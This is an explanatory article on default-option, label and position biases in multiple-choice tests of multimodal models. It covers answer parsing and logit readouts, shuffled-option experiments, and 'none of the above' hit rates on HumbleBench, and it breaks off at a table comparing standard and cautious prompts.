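# Default-option and position biases in multiple-choice tests of multimodal models

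## How multiple-choice tests of multimodal models are built and scored

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images or video as well as text and usually reply in text. Researchers grade them mostly on multiple-choice questions. The model receives a picture or clip, a question and a short list of possible answers, and must pick one. A model that cannot tell which answer is correct may still favor the first option in the list, the letter "A", or a hedge such as "none of the above". These tendencies are called default-option and position biases, and they can change a test score without any change in how well the model reads the image.

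Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are convenient. *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reply limited to one of a few letters is much easier to grade than free text. According to *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), the format remains the standard for testing video models, although its structural drawbacks have been known since at least 2021.

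### One item from prompt to score

Among the images that Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, turned into test questions is a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird. A simplified question about such a photograph, with a hedge added as the fourth option, might read:

> Which bird is in the picture? Answer with one letter.
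> A. Red-winged blackbird
> B. Yellow-headed blackbird
> C. Brewer's blackbird
> D. None of the above

The image, question and options make up one *item*. Option B is the *key*, the option that counts as correct, and the other three are *distractors*. An option's *position* is its place in the list, and its *label* is the letter attached to it. "None of the above" (NOTA) is a *hedge option*, because a model can choose it without giving a concrete answer.

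An item's difficulty depends on its distractors. Atabuzzaman and colleagues chose theirs with CLIP, a model that maps similar texts to nearby vectors. Easy items used distractors such as vehicles or food, medium items used other birds, and hard items used the species whose descriptions were most similar to the correct bird's. The example above is a hard item. A model that can tell a bird from a truck never has to guess on the easy version, but it may well have to guess on this one.

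The layout of the text also affects scores, and there is no standard layout. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 layouts on seven models, changing only the style of the labels, the punctuation after them and the separator between options. Replacing lowercase letters with digits lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, while replacing them with capitals raised it by about 6. On one image test, A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision ranked second-lowest with one layout and first with another, a difference of nearly 50 points. The options were rotated in every run, so a simple preference for one position in the list explains little of these differences.

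Inside the model, a vision encoder converts the image into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model continues the combined sequence of image and text. The language model therefore produces the answer letter as it produces any other token (a short piece of text), by probability. This means that biases text-only models have with lists and letters can also appear in image tests.

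### Two ways of reading the answer

The evaluator now has to turn the model's output into one of the four letters. The method for doing so is the *readout*.

In one common scoring method, the model writes a reply and a program, the parser, looks for the choice in it. The reply may be just "B", but it may also be "(B)", "Answer: B", or a paragraph that discusses several options before choosing one. The parser for *LEMON* (2026), a test on instructional videos, first uses fixed rules to match a list of such forms. It sends the remaining replies to the language model GPT-4o, and a reply that GPT-4o cannot assign to an option counts as wrong. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a test built from educational exams, fixed rules found no match in about half of the cases. Some replies contain no choice at all, as when a model that received no image answers that it needs one. *Finding Culture-Sensitive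 Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks for the option's text instead of its letter, to avoid a preference for certain letters. If the reply mentions several options, the last one counts.

Parsing can change a score drastically. Piercy and colleagues ran the video test QBench-Video with the video withheld and scored the same replies twice. The scorer released with the test gave 17.3%, and a more permissive one gave 50.8%. Of the 868 replies, 562 were a letter in parentheses, which the released scorer rejects. Blind guessing would score 37.3% on this test, so the lower result could be mistaken for a strong bias towards wrong options, when the parser caused it. Rosenthal and colleagues guard against this by reporting *coverage*, the share of replies that are a valid label, alongside accuracy. For two of their models, coverage fell to zero when the labels were digits.

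The other readout skips the writing. Before a language model produces its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, keeps only the logits of the labels, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ for *n* options, and converts them into probabilities:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

The evaluator records the label with the highest probability as the model's answer. This takes one pass through the model and requires no parsing of generated text. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D in the bird item are 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 1.0. The probabilities are then about 44%, 30%, 10% and 16%, so the recorded answer is A, the red-winged blackbird, which is wrong. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) describes ranking the labels' first-token probabilities as the dominant probability-based method, though Rosenthal and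 colleagues note that evaluators use it less with multimodal models than with text models.

Dividing the four options' probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 100%, hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in text models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with five numbers allowed as replies. On one item, Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on "A" because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five numbers together received about five parts in a trillion of the probability, but rescaling them still produced a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance.

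That mistake is much less likely with a plain image question and a clear instruction. But a similar problem arises when a model reasons before it answers, since its first token may be "The" and its choice may come several sentences later. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states explicitly that first-token probabilities do not measure that final choice. Two evaluators can therefore record different answers from the same model on the same items if one uses first-token probabilities and the other reads the final choice, and a preference for "A" under one method may not appear under the other.

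### Accuracy and chance

An item scores 1 if the recorded answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average score over all items. On the bird item, answers of A, C and D all score 0. Because accuracy doesn't show which wrong option the model chose, any evidence of a default option has to come from the individual answers.

A guesser who picks each of *n* options equally often is right with probability 1/*n*, so chance accuracy is 25% with four options and 20% with five. When the number of options varies, chance accuracy is the average of 1/*n* over the items. Piercy and colleagues calculate 37.3% this way for QBench-Video, whose items have two to four options.

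A model that always answers "D" scores the share of items whose key is D, which equals the chance score of 1/*n* only if the test's makers spread the keys evenly. A model can also score above 1/*n* without using the picture. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 47.6% without any video on EgoSchema, a video test where chance is 20%, because some answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions and options.

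### Four reasons for a wrong choice

In the worked example, the model chose A. It may have misidentified the bird as a red-winged blackbird, which would be a content error. It may equally have favoured the first position or the letter "A".

In the simplest model that Zhang considers, each logit is the sum of one part for the option's content and one for its position. If content alone gives options A to D logits of 1.2, 1.6, 0.5 and 1.0, the answer is B, the yellow-headed blackbird. A fixed bonus of 0.8 for the first position raises A, the red-winged blackbird, to 2.0, and the answer changes to A. If the bird had been recognised clearly, with B leading by 3 instead of 0.4, the same bonus would not have changed the answer. Real models follow this sum only approximately, but it explains why a constant position preference can have no visible effect on easy items and still decide the hard ones.

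If the model instead answers D, a fourth possible reason is that the option serves as a hedge. The table shows the answer that each preference alone would produce in three versions of the item. The second version moves NOTA to the front and shifts the birds down by one. (A careful tester would reword it as "none of these", since no options are above it any more.) The third version keeps the options in their original order but labels them from D to A.

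| What drives the choice | Original item | NOTA moved to the front | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | D, NOTA | D, Brewer's blackbird | A, NOTA |
| Label "D" | D, NOTA | D, Brewer's blackbird | D, red-winged blackbird |
| Hedge | D, NOTA | A, NOTA | A, NOTA |
| Plausible content (red-winged blackbird) | A, red-winged blackbird | B, red-winged blackbird | D, red-winged blackbird |

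In the original item the first three rows are identical. If every item puts NOTA last under the letter D, running more items does not help separate a preference for NOTA from a preference for the last position or for the letter D. An unshuffled run of HumbleBench, an image test by Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, has the same problem because NOTA is always the last of its five options.

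Letter and position can be confounded even when no option is a hedge. Chauhan's *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and scored 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions. It chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Because D was also the last option, a bias toward the letter and a bias toward the last position would explain these counts equally well. In EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, position is confounded with content. Zhang notes that every image comes with the same list of land types, with "annual crop" always first, so a model that overuses the first option looks exactly like one that sees crops everywhere. *VisionTrap* (2025) does include a hedge and ties it to a label, telling the model to return the number 5 if its answer would be uncertain.

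Only changing how the options are listed can separate the effects of label, position and content. Atabuzzaman and colleagues listed the options once with labels from A to D and once from D to A. On hard items, LLaVA-v1.5-13B overused "A" regardless of its position, which suggests a bias toward the label. When evaluators reorder the options themselves, they have to match each letter to the option it labeled. A model that answers "A" in every order looks consistent by letter, but Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rightly count it as changing its answer each time, because "A" labels a different option in each version.

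Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) observe in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that standard multimodal tests score each item with its options in a single order. They reordered the options of text and image questions up to six ways for 18 multimodal models. Even the most consistent model, ChatGPT 5.5, changed the content of its answer at least once on 9% of items. Some of those changes may be due to randomness, since a model's output can vary even when the prompt does not.

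### When the hedge is the key

Reordering the options does not show why a model picks NOTA in all three versions of the bird item. The model may be avoiding a commitment, or it may have mistaken the bird for a species that is not on the list, such as a bobolink, and concluded that none of the names fits.

If the photograph showed an actual bobolink, NOTA would be the correct answer, and a model that chose it for good reasons would have recognised that the three concrete options were false. Several tests include such items on purpose. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in vision-language models, uses two of these tests, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. UNK-VQA alters questions or images until the question has no answer, and the model must select an explicit "Unanswerable" option. MM-UPD pairs each solvable item with an unsolvable one, for example a version with the correct answer missing from the list,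 and its strictest measure credits the model only if it handles both.

Choosing a hedge option is not quite the same as declining to answer, so a count of hedge choices is not a count of abstentions. The wording of the hedge also matters, because "none of the above" is a claim about the options, while "cannot be determined" is a claim about the image. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) keeps abstention out of the option list by letting the model reply "ABSTAIN" instead of a label. One version of the prompt offers this reply for when the model is unsure, and another for when no choice is correct. A model may choose an ordinary "none of the above" option in either case, and the recorded letter does not show which.

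### What "default" means

A *default option* is the option that a model chooses disproportionately often when it cannot tell which is correct. Evaluators cannot observe directly that a model "cannot tell", so they infer it from circumstances, such as very similar distractors or a missing image. The term describes the model's behaviour and does not imply a particular cause.

Biases towards particular options can have quite different causes. In an experiment with text models, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) traced part of the bias to training. Models trained on two-option questions overused "A" and "B" when they later faced ten options, while training on ten-option questions made their choices nearly even. *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a test about sustainable development, found that the vision-language model InstructBLIP-7B leaned towards optimistic answers when given the question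 without the image. It did so even when the experimenters changed the order of the options or the style of the labels, so its default depended on the content of the answers rather than their letters.

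## Preference for a position or a letter

In the bird example, a bonus of 0.8 for the first option was enough to change the answer. The general form of that model gives option *i*, when it stands at position *j*, the score

*s*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

Here *c*ᵢ is the content score of option *i* and *b*ⱼ is the bonus for position *j*. The model picks the option with the highest total, so an option at position *j* beats one at position *k* only if its content score exceeds the other's by more than *b*ₖ − *b*ⱼ, the other option's advantage from position.

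Suppose again that the first position has a bonus of 0.8 and the others have none. An evaluator asks each of three four-option questions four times, rotating the options so that each appears first once.

| Item | Key's content lead over the three distractors | Model picks the first option | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 | 1 time in 4 | 4 times in 4 |
| Hard | 0.4, 0.6, 1.1 | 3 times in 4 | 2 times in 4 |
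| Unreadable image | 0, 0, 0 | 4 times in 4 | 1 time in 4 |

On the hard item, the model picks the key when it is first. It also picks the key when the weakest distractor is first, because the key's lead of 1.1 over that distractor is larger than the bonus. If either of the two closer distractors is first, the model picks that distractor. The bonus is the same in all three rows, so a model that picks the first option more often on harder items need not have a stronger preference for it there. The differences between its content scores may be too small to outweigh the bonus.

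Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, make the same assumption for text-only models. They treat the probability of each letter as the product of a prior for the letter and a belief about the option's content, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Their prior combines label bias and position bias. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above, so a bonus of 0.8 multiplies an option's odds against any other option by about 2.2.

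Results from text-only models fit the idea that the bias affects answers more when a model's top options are close in probability. Across 41 models and 12 tests, Ok and colleagues compared items where the model's answer changed when the options were reordered with items where it stayed the same. When one item of each kind was picked at random, the one whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time in the median case. The pattern also held among items that a model got wrong in every order, so accuracy alone does not explain it. Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes the changes.

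### Bias on easy and hard images

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the link between this preference and question difficulty on image questions. They built 63,894 questions from six collections of photographs, covering birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and a broad range of wild species. The model has to choose the written description that matches the picture. Each of the 10,649 classes has an easy, a medium and a hard question with class names in the options, and three more at the same levels without names. Without the name, a model cannot rely on having read about, for example, the yellow-headed blackbird and has to compare the described features with the photograph.

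The distractors are much more similar to the key in hard questions than in easy ones. For birds without names, the average CLIP similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.22 for easy questions, 0.43 for medium ones and 0.85 for hard ones. The keys are spread almost evenly over the letters. Among the 9,962 hard questions about wild species, A is correct 2,469 times, B 2,508, C 2,453 and D 2,532. Some of the small sets are less even (the 70 easy aircraft questions have 21 keys at A and 11 at D), but the keys are very unlikely to explain a large surplus of one letter in a model's answers.

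When the letters are reversed so that "D" comes first, a surplus of answers that stays on "A" suggests a preference for the letter, while one that moves to "D" suggests a preference for the first position. Atabuzzaman and colleagues plotted three models' answers with the letters in both orders on the bird questions without names, using 1,000 images at each level.

LLaVA-v1.5-13B showed no label bias on easy questions, where it chose the letters about equally often. On hard questions, it chose "A" close to three-quarters of the time, nearly three times as often as "A" was correct. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced the letters with digits, the model preferred "1", again whether the labels were in normal or reverse order. It seems to favour whichever symbol normally comes first in a list, even when that symbol comes last.

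InternVL2.5-8B was much steadier. Its answers followed the distribution of the correct answers on easy and medium questions. On hard questions, it moderately favoured "A", with little difference between the two listings.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B are harder to interpret, partly because the paper gives conflicting accounts of one of them. On easy questions, the model slightly favoured "A" regardless of its position. On hard questions with the letters reversed, it overused "D", which then came first. On hard questions with the letters in normal order, the overused option is "C" according to the paper's text but "A" according to its figure captions. The hard-question results show a preference for the first position if the captions are right, but neither a fixed position bonus nor a fixed letter bonus alone explains them if the text is right.

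Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every easy dog question without names correctly when the letters were in normal order, but only 70% when they were reversed. On medium aircraft questions with names, its accuracy fell from 98% to 43%. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost no accuracy on either set. A modest preference for a position or letter should have little effect on easy questions, where the content scores are far apart. More likely, the smaller model often finds the right description but then gives the letter that usually belongs at that place in a list. That would be a failure to connect letters with texts, which can occur even when the model has recognised the dog.

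### Accuracy by key position

Position bias also shows up in accuracy when evaluators move the correct answer through the list. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine open multimodal models, using questions about whether one object is to the left of another, to its right, in front of it or behind it. They ran every possible order of the options, calculated accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer, and divided the lowest value by the highest. A ratio of 1 means that position makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the model is right half as often with the correct answer in its worst position as in its best.

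For the three LLaVA models, the ratio was between 0.33 and 0.67, and accuracy was always highest when the correct answer came first. For the four Qwen models, the ratio was at least 0.85 on every dataset, whether the questions had two, three or four options. For two small InternVL models, it was also at least 0.85 with two options, but fell as low as 0.56 with three or four.

These ratios measure the effect of a preference rather than its size. Under the additive model, a system that judges spatial relations well has large content gaps and a ratio close to 1 even with a considerable position bonus, so part of Qwen's advantage may come from better spatial judgement. The ratios also use accuracies averaged over the models in each family, so opposite preferences within a family could cancel out. Because the letters stay in their usual places, the ratios cannot distinguish a preference for the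 first option from a preference for "A".

Ma and colleagues also found that the effect of position on errors depends on the option's content. They selected 55 cases in which a model was always right with two options but mostly wrong once a particular third word, often "behind", was added. The models got 72% of the prompts wrong when the added word came first, 31% when it came second and 24% when it came third. When an irrelevant word such as "violin" replaced it, they got at most about 4% wrong in any position. The additive model predicts this pattern because a tempting wrong answer needs only a small position bonus to win, while an irrelevant word's content score is too low for the bonus to help.

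Audio models also show position bias. *Hearing the Order* (2025) reports that the accuracy of every audio-language model tested changed when the correct answer was moved to a fixed position. The largest change was nearly 24%, for Phi-4-Multimodal.

### Different models prefer different positions

Many models favour the first option, but by no means all. Zeno, Jedidi and Gomez (2025), in *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong*, showed models a picture of two objects, such as an armchair and a beer bottle, and asked which of four captions was correct. They used every order of the captions, so a model with no preference for any letter would choose each one 25% of the time. The table gives the actual shares for eight of their models, with the underlying language model in brackets where it differs between versions.

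| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 45% | 24% | 18% | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna-7B) | 21% | 24% | 34% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna-13B) | 5% | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Llama3-8B) | 9% | 35% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 38% | 17% | 22% | 23% |
| InstructBLIP | 58% | 14% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52% | 37% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 29% | 33% | 21% |

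Of the four versions of LLaVA-1.6, one overuses "A" and two almost never choose it. Ma and colleagues averaged the results of three LLaVA models, including the Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B versions, so their finding that LLaVA does best when the correct answer comes first may not hold for each model.

The symbols used as labels also affect a model's choices. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the first option 52% of the time when its label was "A", 31% when it was "a" and 22% when it was "1". Caption order was balanced in all three runs, so the difference must come from the labels. The symbols made less difference for the Vicuna-13B version of LLaVA, which chose the first option 5%, 6% and 13% of the time.

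A model can prefer different letters on different tests, so a bias measured on one test cannot be assumed to hold on another. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the kind of distortion in an image, found that most models spread their answers fairly evenly over the positions. The exception was Qwen2-VL-7B, which had an extreme preference for C and D, the two letters it almost never chose in the caption test. *DistortBench* suggests that the model had trouble following the required answer format.

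Text-only models also differ in which option they favour. Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D, while the instruction-trained Falcon-40B scored 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. According to *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a marked bias towards the third.

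Most of the image results above come from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and larger models may well be less affected. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst key positions for text-only questions. When models answered directly in English, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Larger models did not always have smaller gaps, as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a gap of 12.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter version 6.6. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 to 1.5. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

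### Where the preference comes from

A model may prefer an option for its letter or for its position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled or removed the option letters in text-only questions and measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, as a standard deviation. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and the model had to write out its chosen option. This is causal evidence that labels contribute to the bias, although removing them also changes what the model has to produce. Some models, including Llama-30B, still showed a clear preference without letters. In two Llama-2 models, the variation increased slightly on some tests, possibly because a letter preference and a position preference had been partly cancelling each other.

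One proposed cause of the preference is how often each letter appears in the training data. *Addressing Blind Guessing*, a study of video-language models, attributes the bias to positional patterns the models saw during training. Causal evidence that training can have this effect comes from text models. In the training experiment in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, models trained on two-option questions later overused "A" and "B". Examples in the prompt can also shift a preference without any training. When Li and colleagues put five solved questions before each new one, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed.

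However, letter frequencies are unlikely to explain everything. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among Llama models of several sizes trained on the same data. If the models had only reproduced the letter frequencies in that data, their preferences should have been similar. *ABCD* (2026), another text-only study, also suggests that using "X" as a label may introduce a bias because people often use it to mark wrong answers.

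A second explanation is that multimodal models inherit order effects from the language model inside them. The LLaVA-1.6 results offer some support, since the preferred letter changes with the language model, but the versions may differ in other ways too. Text-only models also have such preferences, which is consistent with inheritance but does not prove it.

Ma and colleagues provide a more direct test of the language side, though they designed it to target the pull of particular spatial words. They trained only the language model and left the image-processing parts unchanged. The training pictures showed a single pair of objects, and the correct letters were balanced so that no letter gained an advantage. On one set of computer-generated pictures, the Mistral-7B version of LLaVA-1.6 went from 0% to 100%, with an item counted as correct only if the model was right in all 24 orders of the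 options. Position no longer decided any of those answers after the training, but the training may have widened the content gaps without removing the position bonus. The experiments in which Ma and colleagues copied internal states from one prompt to another also targeted spatial words. The work shows that changing the language model can eliminate order-dependent errors, but it does not locate the source of the bonus.

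It is also unclear why the first place should be special. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined two text-only models and found that both represent the first option differently from the rest. They suggest that when a model reads the first option, it has no earlier option to compare it with and cannot already have found the correct one. They did not test whether this difference leads models to choose the first option more often.

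The third explanation is weak binding, in which the model does not reliably connect a letter with the text beside it. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that weak binding is the main cause of the bias that remains in text models after fine-tuning, and propose training to strengthen the connection.

Wong and colleagues found that binding is a separate step. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's choice from its internal state. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the chosen option's place in the list. When they reassigned the letters without moving the texts, the probe at that point still identified the place but not the new letter, which only became readable shortly before the answer. They then took the part of the internal state that the probe reads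 and copied it from one prompt into another. This strongly affected the answer when done at the last token before it, but had almost no effect when done at the end of the option list. The result is causal evidence that a late step controls the letter, but Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias, so the experiment does not show that errors in this step cause it.

Among multimodal models, Rosenthal and colleagues found a related problem in how some models split text into tokens. In certain layouts, "(A" becomes a single token, so the bare "A" that the model should answer with never appears in its input. Accuracy often fell in these layouts. Gemma-3, which kept the labels separate in every layout, varied least of the seven models. This tokenization could plausibly cause binding to fail, but the evidence from comparing models is only correlational. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's losses on easy questions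 with reversed letters are also consistent with a binding failure.

Weak binding alone cannot explain a surplus of "A" answers, because random mix-ups would spread the answers across all the letters. The model must also fall back on a particular letter when binding fails, and that preference could come from learned frequencies or an inherited order effect.

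## When models choose "none of the above", and when they fail to

In the additive model of the previous section, a concrete option wins if its total is higher than its rivals' totals, even if it fits the picture poorly. But NOTA is correct only if every concrete option is false, so to use it properly, a model has to check whether even the best concrete option is good enough.

Suppose the photograph in the bird item shows a bobolink, and the three blackbirds get content scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. If NOTA's score stays fixed at 1.0, its value in the earlier example, it works as a threshold, and the model answers NOTA only when no concrete option scores higher. The red-winged blackbird scores 1.2, so the model wrongly picks it. With a threshold of 1.4, the model would answer NOTA here and would still choose the yellow-headed blackbird in the original photograph, where the correct option scored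 1.6. With a threshold of 1.8, it would answer NOTA for both photographs.

A model can misuse "none of the above" (NOTA) because its threshold for choosing it is too high or too low, or because it scores right and wrong options too similarly for any threshold to work well. Telling these problems apart takes two measurements. The *NOTA hit rate* is how often a model chooses NOTA when NOTA is correct, and the *false-NOTA rate* is how often it chooses NOTA when another option is correct. A high hit rate alone means little, since a model that always answers NOTA has a hit rate of 100%.

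### Choosing the least incorrect option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models pick the most acceptable option without ruling out the others. They tested this on seven text models with general-knowledge and medical questions. To exclude order effects, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options.

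Each option was then turned into a separate true-or-false question. On the general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options but also 58% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options and 27% of the wrong ones. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, Llama 3 70B chose it 23% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, although both had reliably found the correct option when it was there.

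These results support the hypothesis, though a general tendency to answer "yes" could also explain why the models accepted so many wrong options. Two of the other tests provide weaker evidence. In one, the researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its chosen option with meaningless characters. The models then selected the key 31% to 58% of the time, but guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time. In the other, the models could select several options, and their selections included the key in 79% to 94% of cases, but a model that selects most of the list will usually include the key even if it can't identify the right answer.

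Larger tests confirm that the difficulty lies in rejecting the whole list. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 text models on two altered versions of MMLU questions. When "none of the above" (NOTA) replaced the correct answer, accuracy fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When NOTA replaced a distractor, accuracy stayed close to its original level, so the presence of the phrase alone does little harm.

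The losses were much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate a mathematical answer first and then look for it in the list, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. Flawed questions may also account for some of the loss. If NOTA replaces "a fetus" in a question about stages of development, "an embryo" may still look like a reasonable answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen out such questions, but its judgements agreed with human ones on only 72% of a sample.

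The plausibility of the wrong options also matters. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When random options replaced the relevant ones, the models chose NOTA on 93% to 100% of the lists. On human-rights cases where none of the listed legal articles was correct, they chose it on only 7% to 37%. The legal task is also harder in other ways, but a threshold would produce this contrast, because random options score far below it while a relevant but wrong article may score above it.

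A model might miss a NOTA answer because it misread the image. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the MM-UPD test, removed this possibility by giving the model the answer in the prompt. For example, a prompt might state that the answer is three and then offer two, four, eight and NOTA. GPT-4o chose NOTA correctly for most types of question. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did very poorly, although they only had to compare the stated answer with the list, so at least part of their difficulty is with language.

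### Hit rates and false-NOTA rates on HumbleBench

The October 2026 version of HumbleBench reports both rates for 27 multimodal models. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo annotations of 4,500 photographs and had it write questions about the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Four members of the team compared all 41,843 candidate questions with the photographs. They deleted 45%, which left 22,831 items, and corrected another 11%. Each item has four concrete options followed by "none of the above", which is the correct answer for 14.57% of items.

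| Model | Accuracy | NOTA hit rate | False-NOTA rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 51.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.1% | 47.4% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 73.5% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 38.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 72.4% | 37.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65.3% | 10.2% | 0.6% |
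| Cambrian-8B | 55.6% | 65.3% | 28.6% |
| Average of 20 open models | 64.7% | 25.7% | 5.2% |

The two Gemini models chose "none of the above" (NOTA) on about 52% of the items where it was correct. Only Cambrian-8B did so more often, and it also chose NOTA on 29% of the items where another option was correct.

A model's NOTA answers can be unreliable even when its false-NOTA rate is low. Items with a concrete key are almost six times as common as items with NOTA as the key, so even a low rate produces many wrong NOTA answers. Only about 46% of the NOTA answers from the 20 open models were correct.

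Tong and colleagues also removed the correct answer from every item where it wasn't already NOTA, so that NOTA was always correct. The open models chose it on 26.6% of these items on average, about as often as they would have by guessing at random among the remaining options. Rates ranged from 8.9% for Llama 3.2 to 60.7% for Cambrian-8B.

In this run, many of the errors were not simple failures to recognise what was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the concrete key on 79% of the items that had one, but chose NOTA on only 29% of the items once the key was removed. So on at least half of the items with a concrete key, the model picked the right option when it was available and a wrong one when it was not. The least-incorrect-option hypothesis predicts this pattern, although some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

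### Position preferences that look like caution or overconfidence

NOTA is always last in the standard version of HumbleBench, so a model's preference for certain positions can affect both rates. For most models the effect is small. When Tong and colleagues shuffled all five options, the average hit rate of the open models fell from 25.7% to 24.2%. The average was 22.7% when NOTA came first and 26.3% when it came last. NOTA's usual place at the end therefore does not cause the low hit rates.

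Ovis-2 is an exception. Much of its apparent caution in the standard order was a preference for the last option. In that order, its hit rate was 33.0% and its false-NOTA rate was 12.8%, the third-highest among the open models. After shuffling, these rates fell to 19.3% and 2.3%. On the shuffled items, its hit rate was 29.3% when NOTA was last, but no higher than 19.8% when NOTA was in any other position.

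DeepSeek-VL2, by contrast, appeared very reluctant to hedge. In the standard order, its hit rate was 11.7% and its false-NOTA rate was 1.3%. With the options shuffled, it chose one of the first two on 63% of the items, though only 40% of the correct answers were there. A model that avoids the end of the list will seldom choose NOTA when it is always last.

It is unclear how much of DeepSeek-VL2's low hit rate comes from this preference. In the standard order, the model found 71% of the concrete keys, which were spread fairly evenly over the first four positions. It could hardly have done so if its preference had been as strong as it was after shuffling, when its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 36%. Moving NOTA away from the end therefore seems to have strengthened the preference.

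### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

A prompt can make a model choose NOTA more often without improving its ability to recognise when NOTA is correct. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures this tendency and this ability separately. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence that no concrete option fits, and that the model answers NOTA when this evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence varies from item to item along a normal curve, with a higher average when NOTA is correct.

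*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A higher *c* means that the model needs more evidence before it answers NOTA. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-NOTA rate, the formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

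Here *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion *p* of the values below it. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative values.

Tong and colleagues tested the 20 open models with a cautious prompt that told them to choose NOTA if they were uncertain or if the image did not clearly support any of the options. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the average rates without and with this prompt.

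| | Standard prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| NOTA hit rate, *H* | 25.74% | 37.43% |
| False-NOTA rate, *F* | 5.23% | 11.15% |
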